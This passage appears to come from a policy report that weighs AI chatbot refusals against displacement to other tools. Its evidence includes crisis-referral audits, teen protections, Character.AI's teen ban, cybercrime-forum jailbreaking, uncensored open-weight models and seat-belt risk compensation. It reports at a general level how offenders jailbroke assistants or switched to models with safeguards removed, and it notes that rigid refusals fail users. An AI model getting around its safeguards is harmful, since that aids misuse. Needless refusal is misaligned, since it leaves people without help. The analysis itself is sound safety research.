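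Chatbots persisted with a referral only slightly longer when the risk was greater. They continued through an average of 3.0 refusals when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 when the user stated an intention to act. The level of risk made a larger difference after the user changed the subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 40% of the passive cases and 68% of the cases with intent.

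The newer version persisted less in all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions. Average persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines. It fell only slightly in Google's line, where it stayed near the maximum, and in Anthropic's two, where it was already close to zero. The audit does not explain the change. Companies may have been responding to complaints about chatbots that insert crisis numbers where they don't belong.

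The audit measured chatbots' behaviour and involved no real users, so its results can't show which chatbots keep people safest. It has no data on whether anyone called a crisis line, left in frustration or came to harm. Nepal and colleagues consider it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but acknowledge that the right degree of persistence is unknown. Ten similar referrals might persuade one person and drive another away. The scripted user had no age or history and always declined in the same words. The tests used the models' APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

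### Refusing details without ending the conversation

A bare refusal declines to answer and offers little else. It withholds dangerous information without requiring the user to do anything, and because it is short, the chatbot has little chance to start agreeing with the user's hopelessness over a long conversation. But it may also end the only conversation in which the user has mentioned being suicidal.

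NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who disclosed her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died by suicide. Her case could be used to argue for keeping such conversations open, because she told nobody else, or against it, because continuing to talk did not bring in anyone who could help her.

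Research on refusals partly supports the critics. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which rigid refusals left gaps in emotional support and reduced users' satisfaction. In the paper's own simulations, chatbots failed more often as the user became more emotional. Some failures were rigid moralising, while in others the chatbot's empathy weakened its ethical boundaries. The simulation results apply only loosely to suicide, because the simulated users were mostly testing moral limits or justifying bad behaviour. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety, since a user may be dissatisfied because the assistant withheld something dangerous.

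An assistant can avoid much of this conflict by withholding the dangerous detail while continuing to talk. OpenAI's safe-completion approach aims to do this, and most chatbots in the Nepal audit offered to continue the conversation in more than four-fifths of their replies after a refusal. Continuing to talk seems better than only refusing, but it is unclear how long an assistant should do so with someone who has no other support.

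Since May 2026, OpenAI has also let adults name one trusted contact. The company may notify that person if its automated system and trained reviewers detect a serious self-harm concern, according to *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement. This could help with the weakest step in the process, which is relying on the user to make the call. But the feature covers only people who set it up in advance, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that someone already in crisis might find the setup difficult.

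### California's rules and the teenage version of ChatGPT

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 law has required some of these defaults in companion chatbots, which provide ongoing social or emotional company. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

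People harmed by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, highlights this provision as making litigation easier. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The reports will cover referrals, which chatbots already handle well when the danger is explicit, but not how many users then contacted the services.

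Other states have followed, and 16 had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature. The laws' different starting dates may eventually help researchers measure their effects. The report found little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across a population. It still recommended legislation, because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies had not shown enough commitment to safety on their own.

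Stricter defaults for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a teenage version of ChatGPT that applies automatically when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or the company's system estimates that they are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

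ChatGPT's age estimation never worked in these tests. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about middle school and puberty, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on account history, but a teenager who enters a false birth date could apparently use the adult version for at least that long.

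Common Sense Media's referral figures look much worse than those in the Nepal audit. Psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The figures probably differ mainly because the audit's scripted users stated their suicidal thoughts openly, while many of the psychiatrists' prompts concerned depression, psychosis or eating disorders. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline in 88% of replies before the launch and 77% after it. Recognising less explicit signs of danger therefore still seems to be a weak point.

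The decline doesn't necessarily mean that teenagers got worse help. The share of replies encouraging them to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, which may be more useful to a 13-year-old than a phone number. Clinical reviewers also judged much of the later advice sound. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of tests, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the differences. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one, and such unnecessary referrals could teach teenagers to ignore crisis resources when they do need them.

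Parental alerts often failed in testing. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and held conversations of up to an hour that included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the failures, but some accounts had been linked for longer. In weeks of testing on two other accounts, the parents received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

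Parental controls also require a parent to know which service the child uses. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts by parents and teenagers on Reddit. Parents mentioned general assistants about as often as teenagers did (22% and 20% of posts) but companion platforms only about half as often. Reddit users are not typical of all parents and teenagers, but the difference suggests that parents may find it easier to supervise ChatGPT than a companion app they haven't heard of.

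Common Sense Media wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer a safe version, while OpenAI prefers to give them access with protections. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that exclusion would leave young people unprepared for an important technology, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes blanket bans and age verification, and favours parental controls and safeguards against specific, documented harms. The failed alerts weaken the case for relying on parents. But the case for exclusion depends on what teenagers do afterwards, and one large platform has already tried excluding them.

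### Where Character.AI's teenagers went

Character.AI lets people talk to characters created by other users. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In its place, it offered them interactive stories in which the user chooses how the plot develops, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

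Some teenagers could probably stay on the platform by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, describes the platform's age enforcement as weak and says it was easy to sign up with a false age.

The best evidence on users who left Character.AI comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). It found teenagers pleading for alternatives on Reddit and small developers recruiting them there. The founder of OpenCharacter said that users arrived "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities and that he gained his first 10,000 users partly by commenting on a few Reddit posts. Another developer, whose site HereHaven mainly attracted users aged about 16 to 25, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI.

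Some of the alternatives were more dangerous. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed required no proof of age beyond a ticked box, and some offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm. OpenCharacter let users connect models with their safeguards removed. Its founder and the developer of another site, Seewa AI, could read users' private conversations.

These accounts show that displacement happened but not how common it was. OpenCharacter, which did not collect users' ages, grew to about 100,000 users, according to its founder, while Character.AI had millions. Nobody has published a count of how many teenagers stopped using companion chatbots, lied about their age, switched to a general assistant or joined a site like these.

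The missing numbers could change the conclusion. When people can go to several places, the displacement ratio is the sum of the share who go to each place multiplied by how harmful it is compared with the original:

d = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of the excluded teenagers stop, 30% move to a service half as harmful as Character.AI, and 10% move to one five times as harmful. Then d is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.65, and the ban still reduces total harm by about a third of the harm it blocks on Character.AI. If only 50% stop and 20% move to the more harmful service, d rises to 1.15 and the ban increases total harm.

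Losing access to a chatbot can itself be distressing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as probably written by teenagers. Some users described age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope, and asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. Some grieved even though they knew the companion was artificial. The search terms favoured posts about attachment and distress, so the study can't show how many teenagers felt this way. Character.AI gave its users 27 days' notice. A slower withdrawal with more support might have reduced the distress and the rush to find a replacement.

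A rule that covers many services leaves users fewer easy substitutes. Apple will require an 18+ rating for AI companion apps with romantic or sexual interactions by January 12, 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). The requirement will apply to both small and large developers, but only for apps in Apple's store, so teenagers can still reach sites such as Seewa AI and HereHaven through a web browser.

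## Displacement to other AI models and tools

Some of the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI's open-ended chats moved to riskier companion sites. An adult whom a mainstream assistant refuses has many more alternatives, and the displacement ratio, d, depends on which ones people choose and how much harm they can do with them. No published study appears to have followed refused users to other tools, so any estimate of d has to rely on indirect evidence, such as criminals' discussions of AI and what happened when a country lost access to ChatGPT.

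### What a refused user can do next

The choices differ in how much effort, skill and exposure they involve:

| Next step | Effort to find it | Skill and equipment | Likely quality of help | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | None | None | None | Nobody |
| Rephrase the request | None | Some skill with wording | Up to that of the original assistant | The same company, which may flag the account |
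| Use another assistant | Low, but the user has to learn which one is laxer | An account | Similar or somewhat worse | Another company |
| Run an open-weight model | Moderate | A suitable computer and some setup | Worse than the best closed models | Nobody, if it runs offline |
| Use a search engine or ask someone | Low | Time and the ability to judge sources | Varies widely | The search company or the other person |

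If rephrasing works, the harm still comes through the original assistant, so it lowers c and leaves d unchanged. For the other choices, uplift gives a way to compare each substitute with the original assistant in cases of deliberate misuse. If U is again the harm done with the original assistant relative to the web alone, and U₁, U₂ and so on are the same figure for each substitute, the sum used for Character.AI's teenagers becomes:

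d = s₁ × (U₁ / U) + s₂ × (U₂ / U) + …

The figure for the web is 1. Suppose it is 5 for a leading assistant and 3 for the best open-weight model. If half of the refused users give up, 30% use the web and 20% run the open model, d is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18. If nobody gives up, 80% run the open model and the other 20% use the web, d is 0.52. It would be 0.84 if the open model matched the leading assistant.

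A company can monitor what people type into its assistant, but developers of open-weight models can't see what people do with them on their own computers, as WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out. A criminal who fears detection may start with an offline model and never appear in any company's count of refusals. When a refusal pushes someone offline, the company also loses its chance to notice a pattern, close the account or warn the police.

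### Evidence from cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), provides the most detailed evidence on how would-be offenders respond to safeguards. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025.

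A language model classed only 2.7% of the threads as about AI-assisted coding or hacking. Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads: a random sample of 300, another 300 spread across topics, and the 2,603 that the language model had selected. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples mattered because the language model's selections gave a misleading impression of how forum members mostly used AI.

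Many forum members wanted to get around safeguards. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI" products, supposedly unrestricted chatbots for criminals. People asked for free access and speculated about what the products could do, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of novices succeeding with them. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT could do the same or better.

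Interest shifted to jailbreaking mainstream assistants, which then became harder. After late 2024, users complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Discussion then moved to open-weight models that run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes. These models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results. This is displacement to a worse substitute, so d is greater than 0 but less than 1.

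Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hold back novices who want to misuse AI on a large scale, though they don't stop motivated attackers. This is the best available support for default refusals against crime. It is much less clear how much harm this friction prevented, because AI seems to have given these novices little uplift. They could already get ready-made scripts on the forums, and coding assistants mainly helped people who knew how to program. However, the unrestricted products were mostly weak models, so their failure doesn't show what novices could have done with a leading assistant that never refused.

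The forum members who did profit from AI rarely needed a jailbreak. They used ordinary chatbots to fill spam websites, run social media bots and support romance scams. Assistants rarely refuse such harmless-looking requests, so c is low and these users had no reason to switch to another model or tool.

Forum posts also don't measure crime directly. Members boast, repeat news stories and discuss things they never do, while someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally have produced a market in tools and tutorials, which they did not find. That is a reasonable argument about open forums, but it doesn't cover invitation-only groups, organised crime or state hackers, who have the most skill and probably the least trouble switching tools. The University of Edinburgh's press release, *AI fails to make inroads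 with cybercriminals*, credits safeguards with "significant effects in reducing harm", but an analysis of forum posts can't establish that.

The data also end in December 2025. By May 2026, according to WYSU, the most advanced closed models were becoming good at writing code to exploit security flaws as well as finding them. Novices may gain more from such models than from those in the study, which would make both the refusals and the substitutes more important.

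### Altered open-weight models

Unrestricted models are widely available. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories of open-weight models with altered safety training on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 related repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026. These counts overlap, and many repositories hold copies. 10a Labs classed only 3,471 of its total as original altered models, and most of the others were compressed versions that run on ordinary computers.

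The models are hard to remove because each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, often under other people's accounts, which remain available after the original is deleted. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so a hosting company could still reduce the supply by acting against a few large distributors. This would have less effect on people who had already downloaded the models.

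Download counts are an imprecise measure of use. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for much of the total. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes, someone who moves to a new machine may download the same model again.

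10a Labs also looked for software built on altered models and found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, but nobody measured its accuracy. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the applications averaged roughly seven each (about 11,600 in total), so most of them probably have few users.

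New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This rise began before a surge in altered models, and 10a Labs links the rise to easier installation. Inconvenience therefore seems to limit displacement more than the supply of altered models does. Some remaining obstacles are also disappearing. Of the applications, 110 mention a connection to the messaging app Telegram, which can spare users any technical setup. At least one company also sells online access to altered models, so its customers don't need a powerful computer.

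None of these counts measures how many people switch after a refusal. Many users have other motives, and security researchers have legitimate uses for unrestricted models. The evidence of switching is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that a user on one cybercrime forum asked how to get around an assistant's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool for altering open-weight models.

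A user who is refused may not need an altered model. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, gave 17 open models ten prompts, ten times each. The models gave harmful content in 68% of their answers about silencers and untraceable "ghost guns". They did so in 44% of answers to a request for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, though most of the details were wrong.

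ADL combined refusals, harmful content and evasive disclaimers into a score out of 100. The open models it ranked scored between 57 (Google's Gemma-3) and 84 (Microsoft's Phi-4). Of the two closed models ADL tested for comparison, GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored only 75. By this measure, someone who switched from GPT-5 to Phi-4 would have moved to a safer model. The measure is crude because it rewards refusals and detects harmful content partly by keywords, which counts against the partial answers that GPT-5 gives by design. An open model from OpenAI scored 99 largely by refusing nearly everything. Still, whether a model is open or closed doesn't reliably predict how much it will refuse, and someone who tries several ordinary models has a fair chance of finding one that answers.

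### How far open models trail the best closed ones

How much harm moves to open-weight models depends on how capable those models are. In November 2025, the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the gap had narrowed, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In late 2026, open-weight models still trail by some months.

A refusal by the newest closed model therefore delays misuse, and the delay is more useful when people can use it to remove the danger. In cybersecurity, companies can use the time to find and fix the flaws that the new model can exploit. WYSU reports that security researchers think defenders with closed models may still have an advantage over attackers with open ones.

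For some tasks, the gap between the best models and open models no longer matters. A scammer who needs fluent, friendly messages doesn't need the best model, and an open model from a year or two ago may do nearly as well. The relative harm of the substitute is close to 1 in such cases. It is lower for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as finding a subtle flaw in well-tested software, but it rises each time a better open model appears.

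Moonshot tried to make one of these substitutes, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous by leaving cyberattack material out of its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase between the two versions. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, Sebastian Raschka reported in December 2026. Someone who switches to it still gets a far better hacking tool than the previous version.

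Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which probably explains why removing attack material had a limited effect. The approach may work better for biological weapons, where more of the danger lies in specialised knowledge. Early research cited by WYSU found that filtering such material out of the training data made models less likely to give harmful information. *International AI Safety Report 2025* also calls filtering a more robust protection for open-weight models, though it considers the available techniques immature overall.

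### Italy's ChatGPT ban

From April 1, 2023 until late that month, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban took a popular assistant away from a whole country at once while neighbouring countries kept it, although it wasn't meant to prevent misuse.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked for signs that people in Italy were getting around the ban, using other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened without it. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose. They were 52.2 points higher than expected on Google's standardised scale on the first working day of the ban, and averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%,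 while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

The first version of their paper, in April 2023, covered about 8,000 programmers on GitHub and estimated that the ban cut output in Italy by around half over two working days, after which it recovered. The 2024 paper replaced this with an analysis of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no systematic change in experienced users' overall output, although they closed slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, perhaps because ChatGPT had been distracting them or giving them faulty code.

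The revision also weakens the argument that programmers soon found a way back to ChatGPT, because a sharp fall followed by a quick recovery had looked like evidence for it. Without the fall, the argument depends mainly on the search and Tor data, which support it only in part. Search interest faded over the next three days, which could mean that people had found a working VPN or that they had lost interest. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use and did not measure how many people switched to a rival assistant.

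Italy's ChatGPT ban shows that people start looking for a workaround within one working day, but it doesn't provide a value for d. It probably overstates how readily people leave after an ordinary refusal, because the ban took away everything ChatGPT did, while a user who is refused one request can still use the assistant for others. But there were few good alternatives at the time of the ban, and a refused user in late 2026 could try another assistant without a VPN.

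### Grok's image tool

In early 2026 a change to Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, made it easier to create sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. People used its image generator to do this, which led to calls to ban the platform, and the tool was restricted in January.

Such pictures were already for sale in 2023, when a forum advertisement reproduced by Hughes and colleagues offered to make "any girl nude" for $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. The scale of the controversy over Grok suggests that a free and easy tool attracted many people who had never looked for a specialist service. Grok's permissiveness would then have added more than a few victims, and d would be well below 1 for this kind of abuse. Controversy is weak evidence, however, because pictures posted on X are much more visible than pictures made in private.

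As with Google's blocked searches, an analyst could not estimate d from a fall in abusive pictures on X without data on the alternatives, such as visits to undressing sites before and after the change. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge. Prices should rise if refusals by mainstream tools send customers to paid services, and fall if a mainstream tool becomes permissive. Better open-weight image models would also push prices down, so the analyst would have to separate the two effects.

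### Rough values for d

The evidence is too indirect for a single estimate, but it does suggest different ranges for different users. These figures are judgements, and they assume that other mainstream assistants keep similar safeguards:

| Refused user | Most likely response | Rough d |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acting on a passing impulse | Gives up or makes a quick web search | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| A novice who wants to commit a crime | Rephrases, then tries a weaker tool | 0.3 to 0.7 |
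| A skilled offender whose task needs only an older model | Switches to an open-weight model | 0.8 to 1 |
| A skilled offender whose task needs the newest closed model | Switches but gets less help | 0.3 to 0.8, rising as open models improve |

The range for novices is based mostly on the forum study, and the range for impulsive users mostly on the evidence from means restriction. The range for skilled offenders is the least certain because they rarely discuss their methods in public.

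For some people d could exceed 1, as it eventually did when OxyContin users moved to heroin. A less capable model can still be more dangerous if it encourages the user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told WYSU that some altered models respond enthusiastically to talk of building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. A refusal that sends such a person to one of these models could do more harm than a careful conversation would have.

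### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Developers have concluded from displacement that a strict safeguard may be pointless if a rival's model lacks it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly measured the risk from their own models against what other companies' models already made possible.

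Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy was stricter, requiring the company to rigorously confirm the situation, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's policy allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available models that had weaker protection.

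The best argument for these clauses comes from the equation for net harm. If d is close to 1, the safeguard prevents almost no harm, while legitimate users still face mistaken refusals. A company that keeps the safeguard may also lose customers to the less careful rival, so more people would use a model with fewer protections.

But this argument holds only if d is close to 1 for most of the harm. Williams and colleagues list conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same. Offenders have to know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain no extra advantage from using both models together. In the forum study, novices struggled to find anything as good as a mainstream assistant, so switching may not be easy for them. Using both models can also give offenders an advantage. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that developed ransomware by combining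 an altered model with a more capable one that still had its safeguards.

The argument is weaker still for accidental harm. Someone who receives bad medical advice or encouragement towards suicide hasn't gone looking for the least careful assistant. If a second company weakens its protections, its users face a new danger that the first company's failure didn't create. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison fits accidents well but misuse less well, because some criminals, unlike airline passengers, seek out the least safe option.

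The clauses could also lead companies to drop their safeguards one after another, because each company's d depends on what the others do. Suppose three equally popular assistants each block 100 units of harm. While all three have safeguards, 20% of the blocked harm moves to open-weight models (d = 0.2), so each company prevents 80 units. If one company drops its safeguard, it prevents nothing, and its assistant attracts people whom the other two refuse. If d at those two then rises to 0.7, each prevents only 30 units. Both can then argue that their safeguards achieve little, but if both drop them, another 60 units of harm occur.

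Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten companies each make a change that raises total risk by 2%, the combined increase is about 22%, although no single change looked serious. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They add that companies can easily misjudge their rivals' safeguards, since they can't observe all of them and have a commercial reason to underestimate them.

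OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's would slow a cycle in which companies weaken safeguards in response to each other. Two companies that both kept such a promise could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain the stricter one. Both could still weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than those of a third company that had hardly any, so the least careful developer would set the level for everyone. Google DeepMind's policy stated that some protections reduce risk for society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

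## Risk compensation: theory and evidence

Risk compensation, the term R in the equation for net harm, comes from people who continue an activity but take less care because they feel protected. It differs from displacement, which comes from people whom a safeguard turns away. The economist David Henderson gives an example on Econlib. He was driving his family at 65 to 70 miles per hour when his young daughter asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book. He let her, but slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. A driver who takes more care when a belt comes off probably takes less when it is on. Researchers rarely deny that this happens, but they have argued for fifty years about how much of a safety measure's benefit it cancels.

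### The offset model

Suppose a device cuts the loss from each accident by a share s, and its users respond by having more accidents, by a share a. Expected harm is the number of accidents times the average loss from each, so the device multiplies harm by:

(1 − s)(1 + a)

With s = 0.4 and a = 0.2, this is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so harm falls by 28% instead of 40%. The offset, or the share of the expected benefit lost, is 12 of the 40 percentage points, or 30%. In general:

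Offset = a(1 − s) / s

The rise in accidents fully offsets the device's benefit when a = s/(1 − s), which is about 0.67 in this example. If accidents rise by more than that, the device leaves its users worse off than before.

The more effective a safety device is, the more accidents must increase to cancel its benefit. An 11% increase is enough when s is 0.1, but when s is 0.9, accidents would have to increase tenfold. Econlib quotes a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while the number of accidents per race rose. The drivers seem to have compensated, but the restraint was so effective that they kept nearly all of its benefit.

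The device in this model protects only its user. A driver's airbag does nothing for a pedestrian, so harm to pedestrians rises with the number of accidents, by 20% in this example. If cars would kill 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians without the device, they kill about 58 occupants and 24 pedestrians with it. The total falls from 100 to about 82, but four more pedestrians die. If pedestrians had made up 60 of the original 100 deaths, the total would have risen to 100.8, even though occupants were still 28% safer. A device that prevents accidents, such as a better brake, also protects pedestrians, who are worse off only if riskier driving more than cancels its effect.

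Henderson argues that being able to drive faster is a benefit because it saves time. A full account of benefits and harms would include that benefit, but R measures only the added harm. The benefit also helps explain why bystanders can end up worse off, since it goes to the driver while pedestrians bear part of the extra risk.

### The dispute over car safety standards

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these features. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths. He used data from before the standards to estimate how the death rate varied with factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, then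 predicted what later death rates would have been without the standards. The actual rates were no lower than his predictions. Fewer car occupants seemed to have died, but more pedestrians had, and there were more non-fatal accidents, as we would expect if drivers took more risks in safer cars.

Drivers would not have had to become wildly reckless to offset the devices' benefit completely. If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, s is about 0.17, and a 20% rise in accidents is enough to cancel the benefit. In a monograph that December, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) more cautiously described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

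Critics attacked Peltzman's prediction. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains one of these critiques, by Joksch, and a reply. Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to estimate how many people would have died without the standards. He also found that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers disagreed with their actual involvement in accidents.

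Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected in 1977 that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been analyzed separately. Motorcyclist deaths, for example, can rise because more people ride motorcycles, regardless of how car drivers behave. When Robertson changed the model to account for motorcycles and removed measures he considered misleading, the standards appeared to have reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving. Peltzman defended his work, and Robertson replied in *Rejoinder to Peltzman* (1977).

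In 1981 Robertson compared cars built before and after the standards and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Roughly 188,000 people died on American roads in those four years, so on this estimate deaths would have been about 20% higher without the standards. That matches the figure from the engineering studies and implies almost no offset. However, cars built before the standards were also older, and their owners may have driven differently, so the comparison could overstate the standards' effect.

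Later work mostly fell between Peltzman's and Robertson's positions, but closer to Robertson's. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting behaviour in data over time, but the direct effects of the devices appeared to be much larger. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman's claim of a complete offset therefore looks wrong, but these studies disagree on how large the offset was.

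Official counts of lives saved cannot show whether drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. The figure of 328,551 lives saved between 1960 and 2002 is an estimate of how many more people would have died in the crashes that happened if cars had lacked the safety features. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, extends the count to 2012. If safer cars caused some of those crashes by encouraging faster driving, the count leaves out that harm.

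### What seat-belt laws did to driving

Seat-belt laws provided a better test, because American states adopted them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data for every state from 1983 to 1997. To detect risk compensation, they examined deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who don't wear seat belts. A seat-belt law can affect these deaths only by changing how people drive, so they should rise if wearing a belt makes drivers careless.

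Cohen and Einav found that seat belt use had no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars, while deaths among car occupants fell. Some earlier studies had found more deaths where more people wore belts. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of those results, but the effect on people outside cars became insignificant once they accounted for drivers being more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous.

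*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had toughened their laws. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among occupants, and the main estimates again showed no effect on anyone else. But in three of the four analyses that gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose after a state toughened its law. Only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year in Cohen and Einav's data, compared with 35,000 occupants, so a small amount of compensation would be hard to detect.

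Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think most safety research misses compensation by design. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of a crash times the chance of dying in it:

P(death) = P(crash) × P(death, given a crash)

Police reports cover only people who crashed, so studies that rely on them can estimate the second factor but not the first. In the offset model, they measure s but not a. Maheshri and Winston point out that studies of crashes find that seat belts cut deaths by 40–60%, while studies of whole states find reductions of about 10%. They attribute the difference to compensation and to cautious drivers being more likely to wear belts.

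Much of that gap arises simply because a law affects only the people who start wearing a belt because of it. Belt use averaged 30% in states without a law, and Cohen and Einav found that the stricter kind of law raised it by about 22 percentage points. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and the new wearers were typical drivers, occupant deaths should have fallen by about 11%. The estimated reductions of 5–9% are roughly 45–80% of that.

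If compensation explained the whole shortfall, the offset would be between about 20% and 55%. But careful drivers are more likely to obey a seat-belt law, and they have fewer serious crashes in which a belt could help. This and the lack of a clear rise in pedestrian deaths suggest that the true offset was nearer the bottom of that range, or below it.

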